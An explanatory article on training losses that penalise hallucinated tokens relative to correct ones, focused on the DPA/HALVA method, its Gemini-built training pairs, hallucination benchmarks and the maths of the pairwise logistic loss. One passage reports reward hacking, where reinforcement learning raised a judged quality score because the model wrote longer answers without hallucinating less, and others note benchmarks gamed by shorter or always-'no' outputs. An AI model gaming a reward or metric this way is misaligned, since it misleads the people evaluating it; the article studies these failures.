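# Training Losses That Penalise Hallucinated Tokens Relative to Correct Ones

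## Token probabilities, hallucinations and how they are measured

A language model hallucinates when it produces text that its input or the facts do not support. Some remedies use fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a correct wording with a hallucinated one, and the loss (the number that training reduces) compares the probabilities the model gives to the two. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025; first released as a preprint in 2024) is the clearest example. The paper studies models that take an image and an instruction and answer in text. One of these, LLaVA-1.5, described a picture of forks, knives and spoons built from Lego and added a toothpick that was not there, a one-word error in a mostly correct answer. Data-augmented phrase-level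 alignment (DPA) targets such words, and the resulting models are called HALVA. The method aims to make the factual token more probable than the hallucinated one, according to the plain-language account in *HALVA* (Sarkar and Ebrahimi, 2024).

### From scores to the probability of a response

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the context, meaning everything it conditions on (the prompt, any image and the preceding tokens), and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1:

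p(token | context) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

Suppose a model writing a description has produced "a man in a", and its vocabulary holds only three words, with logits of 4 for "white", 3 for "black" and 1 for "green". Their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "white" to that of "black" is exactly 1, the difference between their logits. The logit for "green" doesn't affect this ratio because both probabilities have the same denominator.

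The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the context up to that point. Its log-probability is therefore a sum:

log p(response | prompt) = Σ log p(token j | prompt, tokens before j)

Sarkar and colleagues apply the same rule to a phrase, meaning one or more consecutive tokens such as "white shirt", and add up the log-probabilities of only the tokens inside it. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so a whole response's total tends to be lower when the response is longer. A hundred tokens with a probability of 90% each have a total log-probability of about −10.5. If one of the hundred is a hallucinated token with a probability of 26%, it contributes about −1.3, a small part of the total. Changing a word also changes the context for every token after it, so the log-probabilities of those tokens change too.

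### Unsupported by the input, or false about the world

An answer can be a hallucination in one sense of the word but not the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful to the input but factually wrong, while giving the newer name is correct even though the passage doesn't support it.

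Research on images mostly uses the first sense. Sarkar and colleagues define a response as containing a hallucination if any token in it is not grounded in the input or cannot be verified from it. This definition covers both intrinsic hallucinations, where the caption contradicts the image, and extrinsic hallucinations, where the caption mentions something that can be neither confirmed nor ruled out from the image. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats the two as separate categories.

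The second sense needs a body of facts from outside the prompt. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) judges each statement by whether a knowledge source that users trust, in this case Wikipedia, supports it, rather than by a single global truth. In practice, then, the second sense also depends on support from a source, but the model need not be given that source when it answers.

Training pairs fall into the same two groups. A pair that swaps "white shirt" for "black dress" in the description of a photograph addresses the first sense, since both wordings can be checked against the photograph. So does a pair of summaries of one document, or of transcripts of one recording. A pair of answers to a question with no source, one true and one false, addresses the second. Success with one kind of pair is weak evidence of success with the other. Huang points out that if a passage contains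 a wrong date, a generation method that makes the model rely more on the passage can increase both faithfulness and factual error in the same answer. There is no obvious reason why training could not have the same effect.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning is a blunt tool

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which for each position is minus the log-probability of the correct token. This loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. Suppose a model gives the correct word, "white", 70%. The other 30% might all be on "black", or it might be spread over "plain", "pale" and "light". Cross-entropy is 0.36 in both cases, though the first model will describe the man's shirt as black about three times in ten and the second never will. Training on correct text does usually lower the probability of a hallucinated word such as "black", because probabilities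 must add up to 1, but the loss does not single that word out.

In a preliminary experiment in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to filter out 30%, 50% or 70% of the training data for an image-and-text model, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. Scores on their hallucination benchmark hardly changed. They suspect both that the model lacked negative feedback about its own hallucinations and that their scorer was too weak a filter, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

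Older evidence suggests that a training signal can increase hallucination if it penalises wrong objects too lightly. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared captioning models trained with cross-entropy against the same models trained to maximise CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. For one model, TopDown, CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of captions mentioning an object not in the image rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Several of the models they tested got worse, but not all.

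Sun and colleagues scored responses with a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. One reason to avoid a reward model is the resources it requires. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons and had to fit four models into the memory of one processor. Another is reward hacking, where the language model learns to produce responses that score well without being better. In their experiments, plain reinforcement learning raised the score on a GPT-4-judged test of general answer quality from 86.3 to 93.4, but the hallucination score stayed at 1.8 out of 6. The model had learned to write longer answers. The hallucination score rose to 2.1 only when the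 reward model also received human-written facts about the image. A pairwise loss, the logistic loss on the gap between correct and hallucinated log-probabilities, still uses comparisons but doesn't need a reward model.

Such losses usually need something to hold the rest of the model's behaviour in place. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, normally from just before training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's token distribution has moved from that copy's:

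KL = Σ p_ref(token) · log( p_ref(token) / p_trained(token) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. If training moved the three-word example above from 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5% to 80.0%, 16.5% and 3.5%, the divergence would be about 0.03. A KL term adds this quantity to the loss as a penalty. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so it needs much less memory than training all the weights.

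Contrastive decoding also compares token scores, but it does so during generation and without any training. This can make generation slower. In *Beyond Logits* (2026), a contrastive decoder took 26 minutes 51 seconds on a test that ordinary generation finished in 13 minutes 46 seconds.

### The measures and their scales

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, Sun and colleagues MMHal-Bench, and Min and colleagues FActScore. *AMBER* is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), *MME* by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), and *HallusionBench* by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023). MME-Hall is the part of MME that deals with objects.

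| Measure | What the number is | Scale | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, instance level | Share of object mentions that name an absent object | 0–100% | Lower |
| CHAIR, sentence level | Share of captions with at least one absent object | 0–100% | Lower |
| AMBER CHAIR | Instance-level share for each description, averaged over descriptions | 0–100% | Lower |
| AMBER coverage | Share of the objects annotated in the image that the description mentions | 0–100% | Higher |
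| AMBER hallucination rate | Share of descriptions with at least one absent object | 0–100% | Lower |
| AMBER F1 | Balance of precision and recall on yes/no questions whose true answer is "no" | 0–100 | Higher |
| MME-Hall | Yes/no accuracy on existence, count, position and colour | 0–800 | Higher |
| MMHal-Bench score | Mean GPT-4 rating of open-ended answers | 0–6 | Higher |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Share of answers with a hallucination | 0–1 | Lower |
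| HallusionBench accuracy | Share of yes/no questions answered correctly | 0–100% | Higher |
| HallusionBench yes/no bias | Share of "yes" answers minus the share that should be "yes" | −1 to 1 | Near 0 |
| FActScore | Share of individual claims that a knowledge source supports | 0–100% | Higher |

To compute CHAIR, Rohrbach and colleagues use a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption against 80 object types from the MSCOCO image collection. The metric does not detect wrong colours or mentions of absent objects outside those 80 types. Its sentence-level score is the share of captions that mention an absent object, which ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% for the short captions of 2018. The name "sentence level" is now misleading, because current practice, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), is to ask for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens and count the whole description as one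 unit. Longer descriptions have more chances to include an error, so sentence-level scores are comparable only between descriptions of similar length.

The same problem affects every hallucination rate, which is why it helps to read the rate alongside coverage. If an image has ten annotated objects, one of them a man, and the whole description is "a man", CHAIR is 0% and coverage is 10%. Wang and colleagues cut model descriptions off at different lengths and found that coverage and the hallucination rate rise together as the text grows. A method can therefore lower its hallucination rate just by making the model stop sooner. Sarkar and colleagues show something close to this for EOS, a rival fine-tuning method. Its hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 22.7%, but coverage fell from 51.0% to 49.1% and the descriptions in their CHAIR test became about a fifth shorter. Whether that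 is a bad trade depends on the reader, and Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted fuller captions or more reliable ones. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) guards against the problem by reporting recall, the share of true objects mentioned, next to CHAIR.

Yes/no tests have a different weakness, because models tend to favour one answer. AMBER's F1 combines precision (how often a "no" is right) with recall (how many of the questions whose correct answer is "no" are answered "no"). LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 93.2 and a recall of 62.4, the pattern of a model that answers "yes" too readily. Training that shifts answers towards "no" will raise recall even if the model has not become better at reading images. This matters most for the 4,924 of AMBER's 14,216 yes/no questions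 that ask whether an object exists, because the correct answer to all of them is "no" and a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy over all the questions, which is a partial check.

MME, from Fu and colleagues, is harder to game because it asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, for a maximum of 200. MME-Hall sums four subtasks, for a maximum of 800. A model that always said "yes" would score 50 on each subtask, or 200 in total, which makes 200 a more useful baseline than zero.

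HallusionBench covers more than missing objects, with 1,129 questions about 346 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions. People edited 181 of the images to change the correct answer. Guan and colleagues use these edits to separate language hallucination, where the model ignores the image and answers from what it learned in training, from visual illusion, where it misinterprets the image. They also report question-pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version of the image.

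Models answer MMHal-Bench questions in free text. GPT-4 rates each answer using a list of the image's contents and a human-written reference answer. Sun and colleagues found that it agreed with human judges 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so one answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which an early LLaVA model failed, and they warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

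For text without an image, FActScore splits the response into atomic facts, each a short statement with one piece of information, then checks each fact against the knowledge source. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls these steps generation and validation. Sentences are too coarse a unit, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in the 2023 study mixed supported and unsupported facts. The method weights all facts equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong birthplace. It also measures only precision and excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. In that study, ChatGPT scored 58.3% on biographies after declining 14.2% of the requests, while the older InstructGPT scored 42.5% and declined almost none. Min and colleagues presume that abstaining helped ChatGPT, but they do not estimate by how much.

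## Where pairs of correct and hallucinated wording come from

A pairwise loss needs a correct wording and a hallucinated one for the same input. The correct wording is usually easier to get, because large image collections already come with human annotations. The hallucinated wording can be a mistake the model made itself or, as in DPA, an error inserted into a correct text.

### How DPA builds a pair

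Sarkar and colleagues start from Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images in which people have described many small regions of each picture. One photograph of a skateboarder has about fifty of these short descriptions, such as "white clouds over mountains". The researchers give Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model that accepts images, the photograph, its descriptions and an instruction, in this case to go through the important details of the image. They present the descriptions as the truth and forbid Gemini to add anything new. The correct response is Gemini's answer, which describes a young man in a white shirt and blue jeans skateboarding in a skate park, with graffiti on the ramps and a blue sky above.

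Gemini then rewrites that response without seeing the photograph, replacing things in the picture with things that should not be there. It changes the young man to a young woman, the white shirt to a black dress, the blue jeans to red sneakers, the skateboarding to rollerblading, the skate park to a roller rink, and the blue sky to a white ceiling with lights. The sentences keep nearly the same structure, so the loss can compare each wrong phrase with its correct counterpart.

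Sarkar and colleagues use Gemini to generate the replacements in two ways. For what they call the closed set, they find which objects tend to appear together in a large annotated image collection, then give Gemini a short list of options for each object. They ask it to choose the option that sounds most appropriate, excluding objects known to be in the image. For "pear" at a fruit stall, the options were tomato, gummed label, container, writing and hair, and Gemini chose tomato. For the open set, they provide no list and ask only for something of a similar type, such as one animal for another.

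The skateboarding pair belongs to the open set, so a language model generated the roller rink as a similar alternative, rather than it being selected using co-occurrence counts. The prompt for that pair listed 27 objects to replace, and Gemini also changed the colours.

Sarkar and colleagues use co-occurring objects because they think co-occurrence in training data can cause hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" when asked whether there was a tie in a picture of a wedding cake, and they think this is likely because wedding clothes and wedding cakes often appear together in training data. Naming an object that often accompanies the scene but is absent from the image should therefore resemble an error the model might really make.

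The rest of the set is about 1,500 yes/no questions. Sarkar and colleagues took them from the data of HA-DPO, an earlier method by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), and inverted each correct answer to make the hallucinated one. The correct answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so a model can't satisfy these pairs by always saying "no".

### What the pairs look like in bulk

The closed set has about 9,000 samples and the open set about 11,000, and the yes/no questions bring the total to roughly 21,500. The data contains 28,000 unique pairs of correct and hallucinated phrases and 5,000 unique hallucinated objects. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) released the pairs on the code page for their method, *Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment for Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They also released the separate examples for the KL term, which are a random subset of LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning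 data.

A detailed description averages 71 words and 11.3 altered phrases, or about one every six words, whereas the description of the Lego cutlery contained only one error, an invented toothpick. This density matters because each hallucinated phrase becomes part of the context for the next. Once a text says that a woman is rollerblading, "roller rink" is a natural continuation, whatever the photograph shows. The loss therefore penalises some phrases that are sensible continuations of a false text rather than misreadings of the picture.

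Because Gemini rewrites the text without seeing the image, it sometimes produces a "hallucination" that is true. In one published pair, a man snowboarding down a snowy slope becomes a person snowboarding down a snowy hill. In another, two boys become two children. In these cases the loss lowers the probability of an accurate word, which probably does little harm but doesn't help the model avoid hallucinating. Other edits introduce errors that are hard to imagine any model making. In one, a snowboarder has a hat on his right hand instead of a glove, and water behind him instead of sky.

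### Which parts of the mix matter

Sarkar and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter HALVA model on different parts of the data. The first row of the table shows LLaVA-1.5 before this training.

| Training data | CHAIR, sentence (lower is better) | CHAIR, instance (lower) | AMBER hallucination rate (lower) | AMBER F1 (higher) | MME-Hall (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 15.4 | 36.4 | 74.7 | 648.3 |
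| Closed set | 45.0 | 12.6 | 34.7 | 73.9 | 643.3 |
| Open set | 39.6 | 11.2 | 33.3 | 73.1 | 643.3 |
| Closed + open (50%) | 41.8 | 11.7 | 32.0 | 79.8 | 643.3 |
| Closed + open | 43.6 | 12.6 | 34.0 | 74.1 | 648.3 |
| Closed + open + yes/no (50%) | 43.2 | 11.8 | 32.2 | 82.4 | 641.0 |
| Closed + open + yes/no | 41.4 | 11.7 | 32.2 | 83.4 | 665.0 |

The descriptive pairs reduce hallucination in descriptions whichever set they come from. On AMBER's yes/no questions, training on all the descriptive pairs together gives an F1 of 74.1, slightly below the untrained model, and adding the yes/no questions to the training data raises it to 83.4. From these scores alone, the added questions, about 7% of the samples, appear to account for the whole gain, and training on descriptions appears not to improve the model's answers to direct questions.

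The 50% rows complicate this. With half the data, F1 is 79.8 without the yes/no questions and 82.4 with them, so the questions add 2.6 points at half size, compared with 9.3 at full size. Sarkar and colleagues calculate a standard error of about 0.3 points for an AMBER F1 score, so the limited number of test questions doesn't explain the fall from 79.8 to 74.1 when the amount of descriptive data doubles. Variation between training runs might explain it, as might the settings, which they tuned on the full mix and reused for every row. It is also unclear whether "50%" in the row without yes/no questions means half of everything or half of the open set, although the legend of a related plot reads "50% data", which suggests half of everything. It seems safe to say that the yes/no questions help with yes/no tests, but it is unclear how much of HALVA's improvement on those tests depends on the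 1,500 items.

Most rows in the MME-Hall column are effectively tied, because the test has 240 questions and getting one more right can add five points. Even the rise from 648.3 to 665.0 is not statistically significant in Sarkar and colleagues' analysis.

### Other ways to get a hallucinated wording

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, divide the methods for image-and-text models into two groups, intervention and sampling. Intervention methods either plant an error in a correct text or correct an error in a text the model wrote. DPA and POVID both plant errors. Sampling methods take several responses from the model and pick a better and a worse one. These pairs are called on-policy because both responses come from the model being trained.

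Some pairs come from correcting mistakes that a model actually made. In RLHF-V (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people correct the hallucinated segments of a response, and the original is paired with the corrected version. The two differ mainly where the model went wrong, but someone has to read and fix every response. HA-DPO has an AI model do the rewriting, which is cheaper but can change much more than the errors. Sarkar and colleagues reproduce one HA-DPO pair about a snowboarder in mid-air. The moment is "exciting" in the preferred text and "electrifying" in the rejected one, and otherwise the two give much the same facts in different words. A single example chosen by the developers of a rival method is weak evidence about the rest of the data, but it illustrates the risk that a loss over the whole response will also train the model to prefer some adjectives over others.

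To decide which sampled response is better, RLAIF-V uses feedback from an AI model and SENTINEL uses object detectors. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to factual questions without images. It samples several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a separate model, ANAH-v2, labels every sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. Both answers usually contain a mix of true and false sentences, so the loss skips the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true sentences in the rejected one.

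The range of topics also matters for these pairs. Gu and colleagues got 69.0% of statements correct on their test when a third of the training questions were spread across all 2,682 topics, and 65.0% when the same number of questions came from only a third of the topics.

Nam and Jeong's own method, ViPSy, is meant to make sampled responses depend more on the image. The model being trained captions an image several times, and an image generator turns each caption into a new image. A larger model lists the objects that each new image shares with the original and combines the lists into a written cue. The model being trained then describes the original image again with the cue in its prompt, and the larger model picks the best- and worst-grounded descriptions. The cue is not used in training.

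A pair can also keep the wording fixed and change the image. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) collect a model's wrong answers and use an image editor to create pictures in which those answers are correct. If a spatula is to the left of a pizza but the model tends to place it on the right, the editor produces a version with the spatula on the right. The model then has to match each answer to its picture, which it can't do by learning that one answer is always wrong.

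### Whether planted errors teach enough

The most serious objection to DPA's data is that a model learns little from an edit it would never have produced. If the model already assigns a very low probability to a hat on a snowboarder's hand, lowering that probability slightly will not change what it writes. Meanwhile, the errors it does make may never appear in the training set. DPA uses co-occurring substitutes on the grounds that they resemble real errors.

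The pairwise loss before training indicates how likely the false phrases are under the model compared with the correct ones. It is close to 0 for a pair where the model already gives the correct phrase a much higher probability, and 0.69 where both phrases are equally likely. In the plots from Sarkar and colleagues, the average over the training pairs starts a little below 0.6. If most of the edits had been very unlikely under the model, the average would probably have started much lower. However, these probabilities are conditional on the altered text, where one false phrase makes the next more likely, so they don't measure how often the model would have made the same errors in its own description of the photograph.

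The other measurement compares the closed and open sets. The closed set did worse, with a sentence-level CHAIR of 45.0% against 39.6% for the open set. If co-occurrence were what made the planted errors useful, the closed set should have done better, since its options come directly from co-occurrence data. The result is only weak evidence against the explanation that motivated the method, because the open set is somewhat larger and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Replacing an object with a similar one may better imitate the mistakes models make.

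Gu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for using the model's own responses. They kept the training method fixed and changed where the answers came from. The percentages below show the share of statements in their test that were judged correct, first by ANAH-v2 and then by the FActScore method, which was not used to build the pairs.

| Source of the answers in each pair | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
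|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| The model itself | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| Another model, InternLM2-7B | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| The model itself, with a reference document for the preferred answer only | 39.4% | 16.2% |

Answers from another model still helped, but much less. Part of the gap may be due to the quality of InternLM's answers rather than to their coming from a different model. Poor answer quality is a less likely explanation for the last row, because a reference document should make the preferred answers more accurate, yet the trained model ended up worse than it began. It also wrote far more, making about 2,220 statements on the test, up from about 940 before training. A plausible explanation is that it learned to write the long, detailed answers that a document makes possible, and then had to write them without the document. ViPSy also adds information to the prompt, but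 it gives the same cue for every candidate, so extra help isn't what sets the preferred response apart.

This suggests that both the correct and the hallucinated wording should be text the model could have written. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) similarly concludes, for models that process images, that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a loss on whole responses, relies heavily on on-policy data. In its method, OPA-DPO, an expert corrects the model's responses, and the model is fine-tuned on the corrected versions before DPO so that it is more likely to produce them itself. The method used 4,800 training samples, while the paper says rival methods generally need more than 10,000.

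Nam and Jeong compare several of these methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Source of the pairs | AMBER hallucination rate (lower is better) | HallusionBench accuracy (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 36.8% | 46.8% |
| HALVA | Errors planted in correct text | 33.3% | 48.8% |
| POVID | Errors planted in correct text | 28.7% | 46.5% |
| HA-DPO | Model's responses, rewritten | 30.9% | 48.1% |
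| OPA-DPO | Model's responses, corrected and made on-policy | 13.7% | 47.9% |
| RLAIF-V | Sampled responses, judged by AI | 15.8% | 35.1% |
| SENTINEL | Sampled responses, checked by detectors | 13.6% | 47.6% |
| ViPSy | Sampled responses, guided by a visual cue | 9.6% | 48.1% |

On AMBER, every method with on-policy pairs scores below 16%, while all the others score above 28%. HA-DPO is in the weaker group, above 28%, even though it starts from the model's own responses. This fits the idea that an outside rewrite loses much of the benefit of using those responses.

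But these methods also differ in their losses and amounts of data, so the table can't isolate the effect of where the pairs come from. HALVA's KL term, for example, is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. The comparison also leaves out AMBER coverage, so some of the lower rates could come from descriptions that mention less. On HallusionBench, HALVA has the best score of the eight, and RLAIF-V falls well below the untrained model.

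Results from Cui and colleagues suggest that invented errors can be useful if the model gives them high probability. Training on image edits that ignored the model's mistakes lowered its HallusionBench accuracy from 71.0% to 69.4%, while training on edits based on errors it had actually made raised accuracy to 73.9%. They then added errors found by sampling more varied answers and by listing alternative values for things like colour and position, keeping those to which the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose to 78.2%, though part of that gain may come from having more training examples. This filter requires only the model's own probabilities, but DPA doesn't use one.

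None of these experiments changes the source of the pairs while keeping DPA's loss, and the choice of loss affects the results. When Sarkar and colleagues used their planted pairs with HA-DPO's whole-response loss and retuned its settings, instance-level CHAIR was 14.6%, barely better than the untrained model's 15.4%. The same pairs gave 11.7% with DPA. Planted errors may therefore hurt DPO, which also learns from the surrounding text, more than they hurt a loss applied only to the altered phrases. Sarkar and colleagues couldn't train DPA on HA-DPO's pairs, because the descriptions don't match phrase by phrase. Human-corrected segments like those in RLHF-V might match well enough, and training DPA on them would test the objection more directly than any of the comparisons above.

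## Deriving the pairwise loss and reading its values

Suppose a model is describing a photograph of a man in a white shirt and has written "a young man in a". It assigns a probability of 30% to "white", 45% to "black" and 25% to all other words combined. The pairwise loss uses only the first two numbers. If "white" and "black" were the only words available, the model would pick "white" with probability 30/75, or 40%. The loss is minus the log of that probability.

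### Two candidates instead of a vocabulary

Let p_c be the probability of the correct token and p_h that of the hallucinated one. The loss is

loss = −log[ p_c / (p_c + p_h) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_c gives

loss = log(1 + p_h / p_c) = log(1 + exp(log p_h − log p_c))

The exponent is minus the margin, so the loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is 0.916 in the example. Because both tokens share a context, the margin also equals the difference between their logits.

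This is the loss used in logistic regression, which turns a score into the probability of an outcome through the function 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Here the score is the margin, and the outcome is that the first word of the pair is correct. This is true for every training pair, since whoever built the pair knows which word is which. Ordinary logistic regression also fits a weight for the score, but here the weight stays at 1 and training changes the language model that produces the score.

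The same formula appears in the Bradley–Terry model of contests, where each competitor has a score and competitor a beats competitor b with probability exp(s_a) / (exp(s_a) + exp(s_b)). If the score is a token's log-probability, exp(s) is its probability and the formula becomes p_c / (p_c + p_h). *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) shows, for whole responses, how a two-way softmax becomes a logistic function of the score difference. Reward-model training commonly uses the same formula, but here the scores are the language model's own log-probabilities.

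Cross-entropy has a similar form. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, write it as

cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp(logit of other token − logit of correct token))

where the sum covers every other token in the vocabulary. The pairwise loss keeps one term of that sum. Jiang and colleagues kept several, in order to stop GPT-2 from repeating itself. Their negatives were up to 60 of the preceding tokens, and they added the resulting loss to ordinary cross-entropy. When the model always wrote its most probable next token, the share of repeats among its four-token sequences fell from 50.9% to 0.8%, compared with 1.1% in human text. There was a cost in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. It rose only from 18.0 to 18.7 on passages of 512 tokens, but from 26.0 to 64.0 on passages of 50.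 Repetition is a different problem from hallucination, but the experiment is an early demonstration that a loss of this shape can suppress chosen tokens, and that doing so can make the model worse at prediction.

### What the numbers mean

Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Data Augmented Contrastive Tuning*, the preprint of the DPA paper, point out that the loss is above log 2 (0.693) when the hallucinated token is the more probable. Some worked values, with cross-entropy for comparison:

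| p_c | p_h | Margin | Pairwise loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | −4.50 | 4.511 | 4.605 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | 0.916 | 1.204 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.050 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 0.033 | 0.511 |
| 0.0006 | 0.00002 | 3.40 | 0.033 | 7.419 |

Taking exp(−loss) gives the probability of the correct token in a choice between it and the hallucinated one, so a loss of 0.916 means 40%, 0.693 means 50% and 0.033 means about 97%.

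The last two rows have the same loss because the correct token is 30 times as probable as the hallucinated one in both. But in the last row the two tokens together have a probability of only 0.062%, so the model will almost always write something else. That could be another accurate word, such as "pale", or another hallucination, such as "red". The pairwise loss doesn't depend on how much probability the model gives to other tokens, or on how it divides that probability among them.

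There is an exact relationship between the last two columns:

cross-entropy = pairwise loss − log(p_c + p_h)

For the row with 0.60 and 0.02, the cross-entropy of 0.511 is the sum of the pairwise loss, 0.033, and a second part, 0.478. The pairwise loss covers only the choice within the pair. The second part depends on how likely the model is to write either word. Because the pairwise loss omits this part, it can improve while the correct word becomes less likely, which is one reason to add a KL term.

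A loss below 0.693 also does not guarantee that the hallucination is rare. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 45% and the hallucinated word 30%, the loss is 0.511, but a model that samples words in proportion to their probabilities would still write the hallucinated word three times in ten.

### From one token to a phrase

The preprint presents the loss for a simplified case, with one object in each response, one token for each object, and both tokens at the same position. It calls the method "contrastive tuning". Since a tokenizer can split a word into several pieces, the preprint adds that in practice the method sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a word. The ICLR version from Sarkar and colleagues replaces "contrastive tuning" with "phrase-level alignment" and puts the sum into the main equation as a product of probabilities:

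p(phrase) = Π p(token j | image, prompt, tokens before j in the same response)

loss = (1/N) Σ log(1 + p(hallucinated phrase i) / p(correct phrase i))

N is the number of altered phrases in the response. The change between versions seems to be mostly in the description, since both report the same CHAIR scores for the 7-billion-parameter HALVA model. The main equation and the pseudo-code are safer guides for implementing the loss than the appendix that compares DPA with DPO, which prints an extra minus sign in front of the whole expression that would train the model to hallucinate if implemented literally.

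In the skateboarding example, the correct text begins "A young man in a white shirt" and the hallucinated one "A young woman in a black dress". The two pairs of phrases are "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress". Suppose the model gives "man" a probability of 0.5 and "woman" 0.1. The loss for that pair is log(1.2), or 0.182. If "white" has a probability of 0.4 and "shirt" has 0.5 after "white", the probability of "white shirt" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If "black" has 0.3 and "dress" has 0.4 after "black", the probability of "black dress" is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The loss for the second pair is log(1.6), or 0.470, and the average over both pairs is 0.326.

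The loss depends on how the words are grouped. Suppose the margin is 2 between "white" and "black" but −1 between "shirt" and "dress", so the model favours the wrong garment. If the words are treated as two separate pairs, the losses are 0.127 and 1.313, an average of 0.720. If they are treated as one phrase, the margins sum to 1 and the loss is 0.313. A strong preference for the correct colour can therefore partly hide a preference for the wrong object.

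Averaging within each response also gives a phrase more weight when its response contains fewer phrases. Under the published equation, the one altered word in a yes/no answer has about 11 times the weight of a phrase in an average detailed description. The yes/no questions therefore carry about 7% of the weight, the same as their share of the samples. If the loss instead averaged over all phrases together, they would carry about 0.9%, based on Sarkar and colleagues' counts for each type of data. The pseudo-code ends with a plain mean and does not show which average the training used. This could matter for the large gain in AMBER's yes/no F1 that came with these questions, because averaging over all phrases would give them much less influence.

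### Later phrases have different contexts

The model scores each phrase given the earlier words in the same response, so it scores "white shirt" after "A young man in a" and "black dress" after "A young woman in a". Only the first altered token in a response shares its context with its counterpart. After that, the two probabilities have different softmax denominators, so the margin is no longer a difference between two logits.

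This changes what a high loss means. Suppose the model gives "roller rink" a probability of 0.8 after text about a woman rollerblading, and "skate park" 0.4 after text about a man skateboarding. The loss is log 3, or 1.099, which is higher than the loss for the man's shirt at the start of this section. The shirt's high loss showed that the model gave "black" a higher probability than "white" at the same point in the description. The loss here doesn't show that the model favours "roller rink" over "skate park", because the two probabilities follow different text.

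Scoring both phrases after the correct text would remove this difference, but it would take more computation because the model would have to process a separate sequence for each altered phrase. DPA gets the probabilities of all the phrases by processing each of the two responses once.

### Phrases of unequal length

DPA uses a phrase's total log-probability without dividing it by the number of tokens, so the loss depends on the lengths of the two phrases. Suppose the correct phrase is one token with a probability of 0.5, and the hallucinated phrase is three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The hallucinated phrase has a total probability of 0.125, and the loss is log(1.25), or 0.223. If the correct phrase is the one with three tokens, the loss is log 5, or 1.609. A loss based on the average log-probability per token would be 0.693 in both cases.

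So pairs with a long correct phrase and a short hallucinated one tend to start with a high loss, and pairs with the lengths reversed tend to start with a low one. If Gemini's replacements were usually longer than the originals, many pairs would have a very low loss before training because of length alone. Substituting one object for another of the same type probably keeps the lengths close on average, but individual pairs can differ. In the fruit stall example, the options for replacing "pear" included both "tomato" and "gummed label".

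Summing the log-probabilities still has the advantage of reflecting the phrase's actual probability. Suppose a tokenizer splits "rollerblading" into three pieces with probabilities of 0.10, 0.98 and 0.99. The last two are nearly certain once the first is there, so the word as a whole has a probability of 0.097. Averaging the log-probabilities would give the equivalent of 0.46 per token and make an unlikely word look fairly likely. The sum's bias towards short phrases matters mainly when one phrase has more words than the other.

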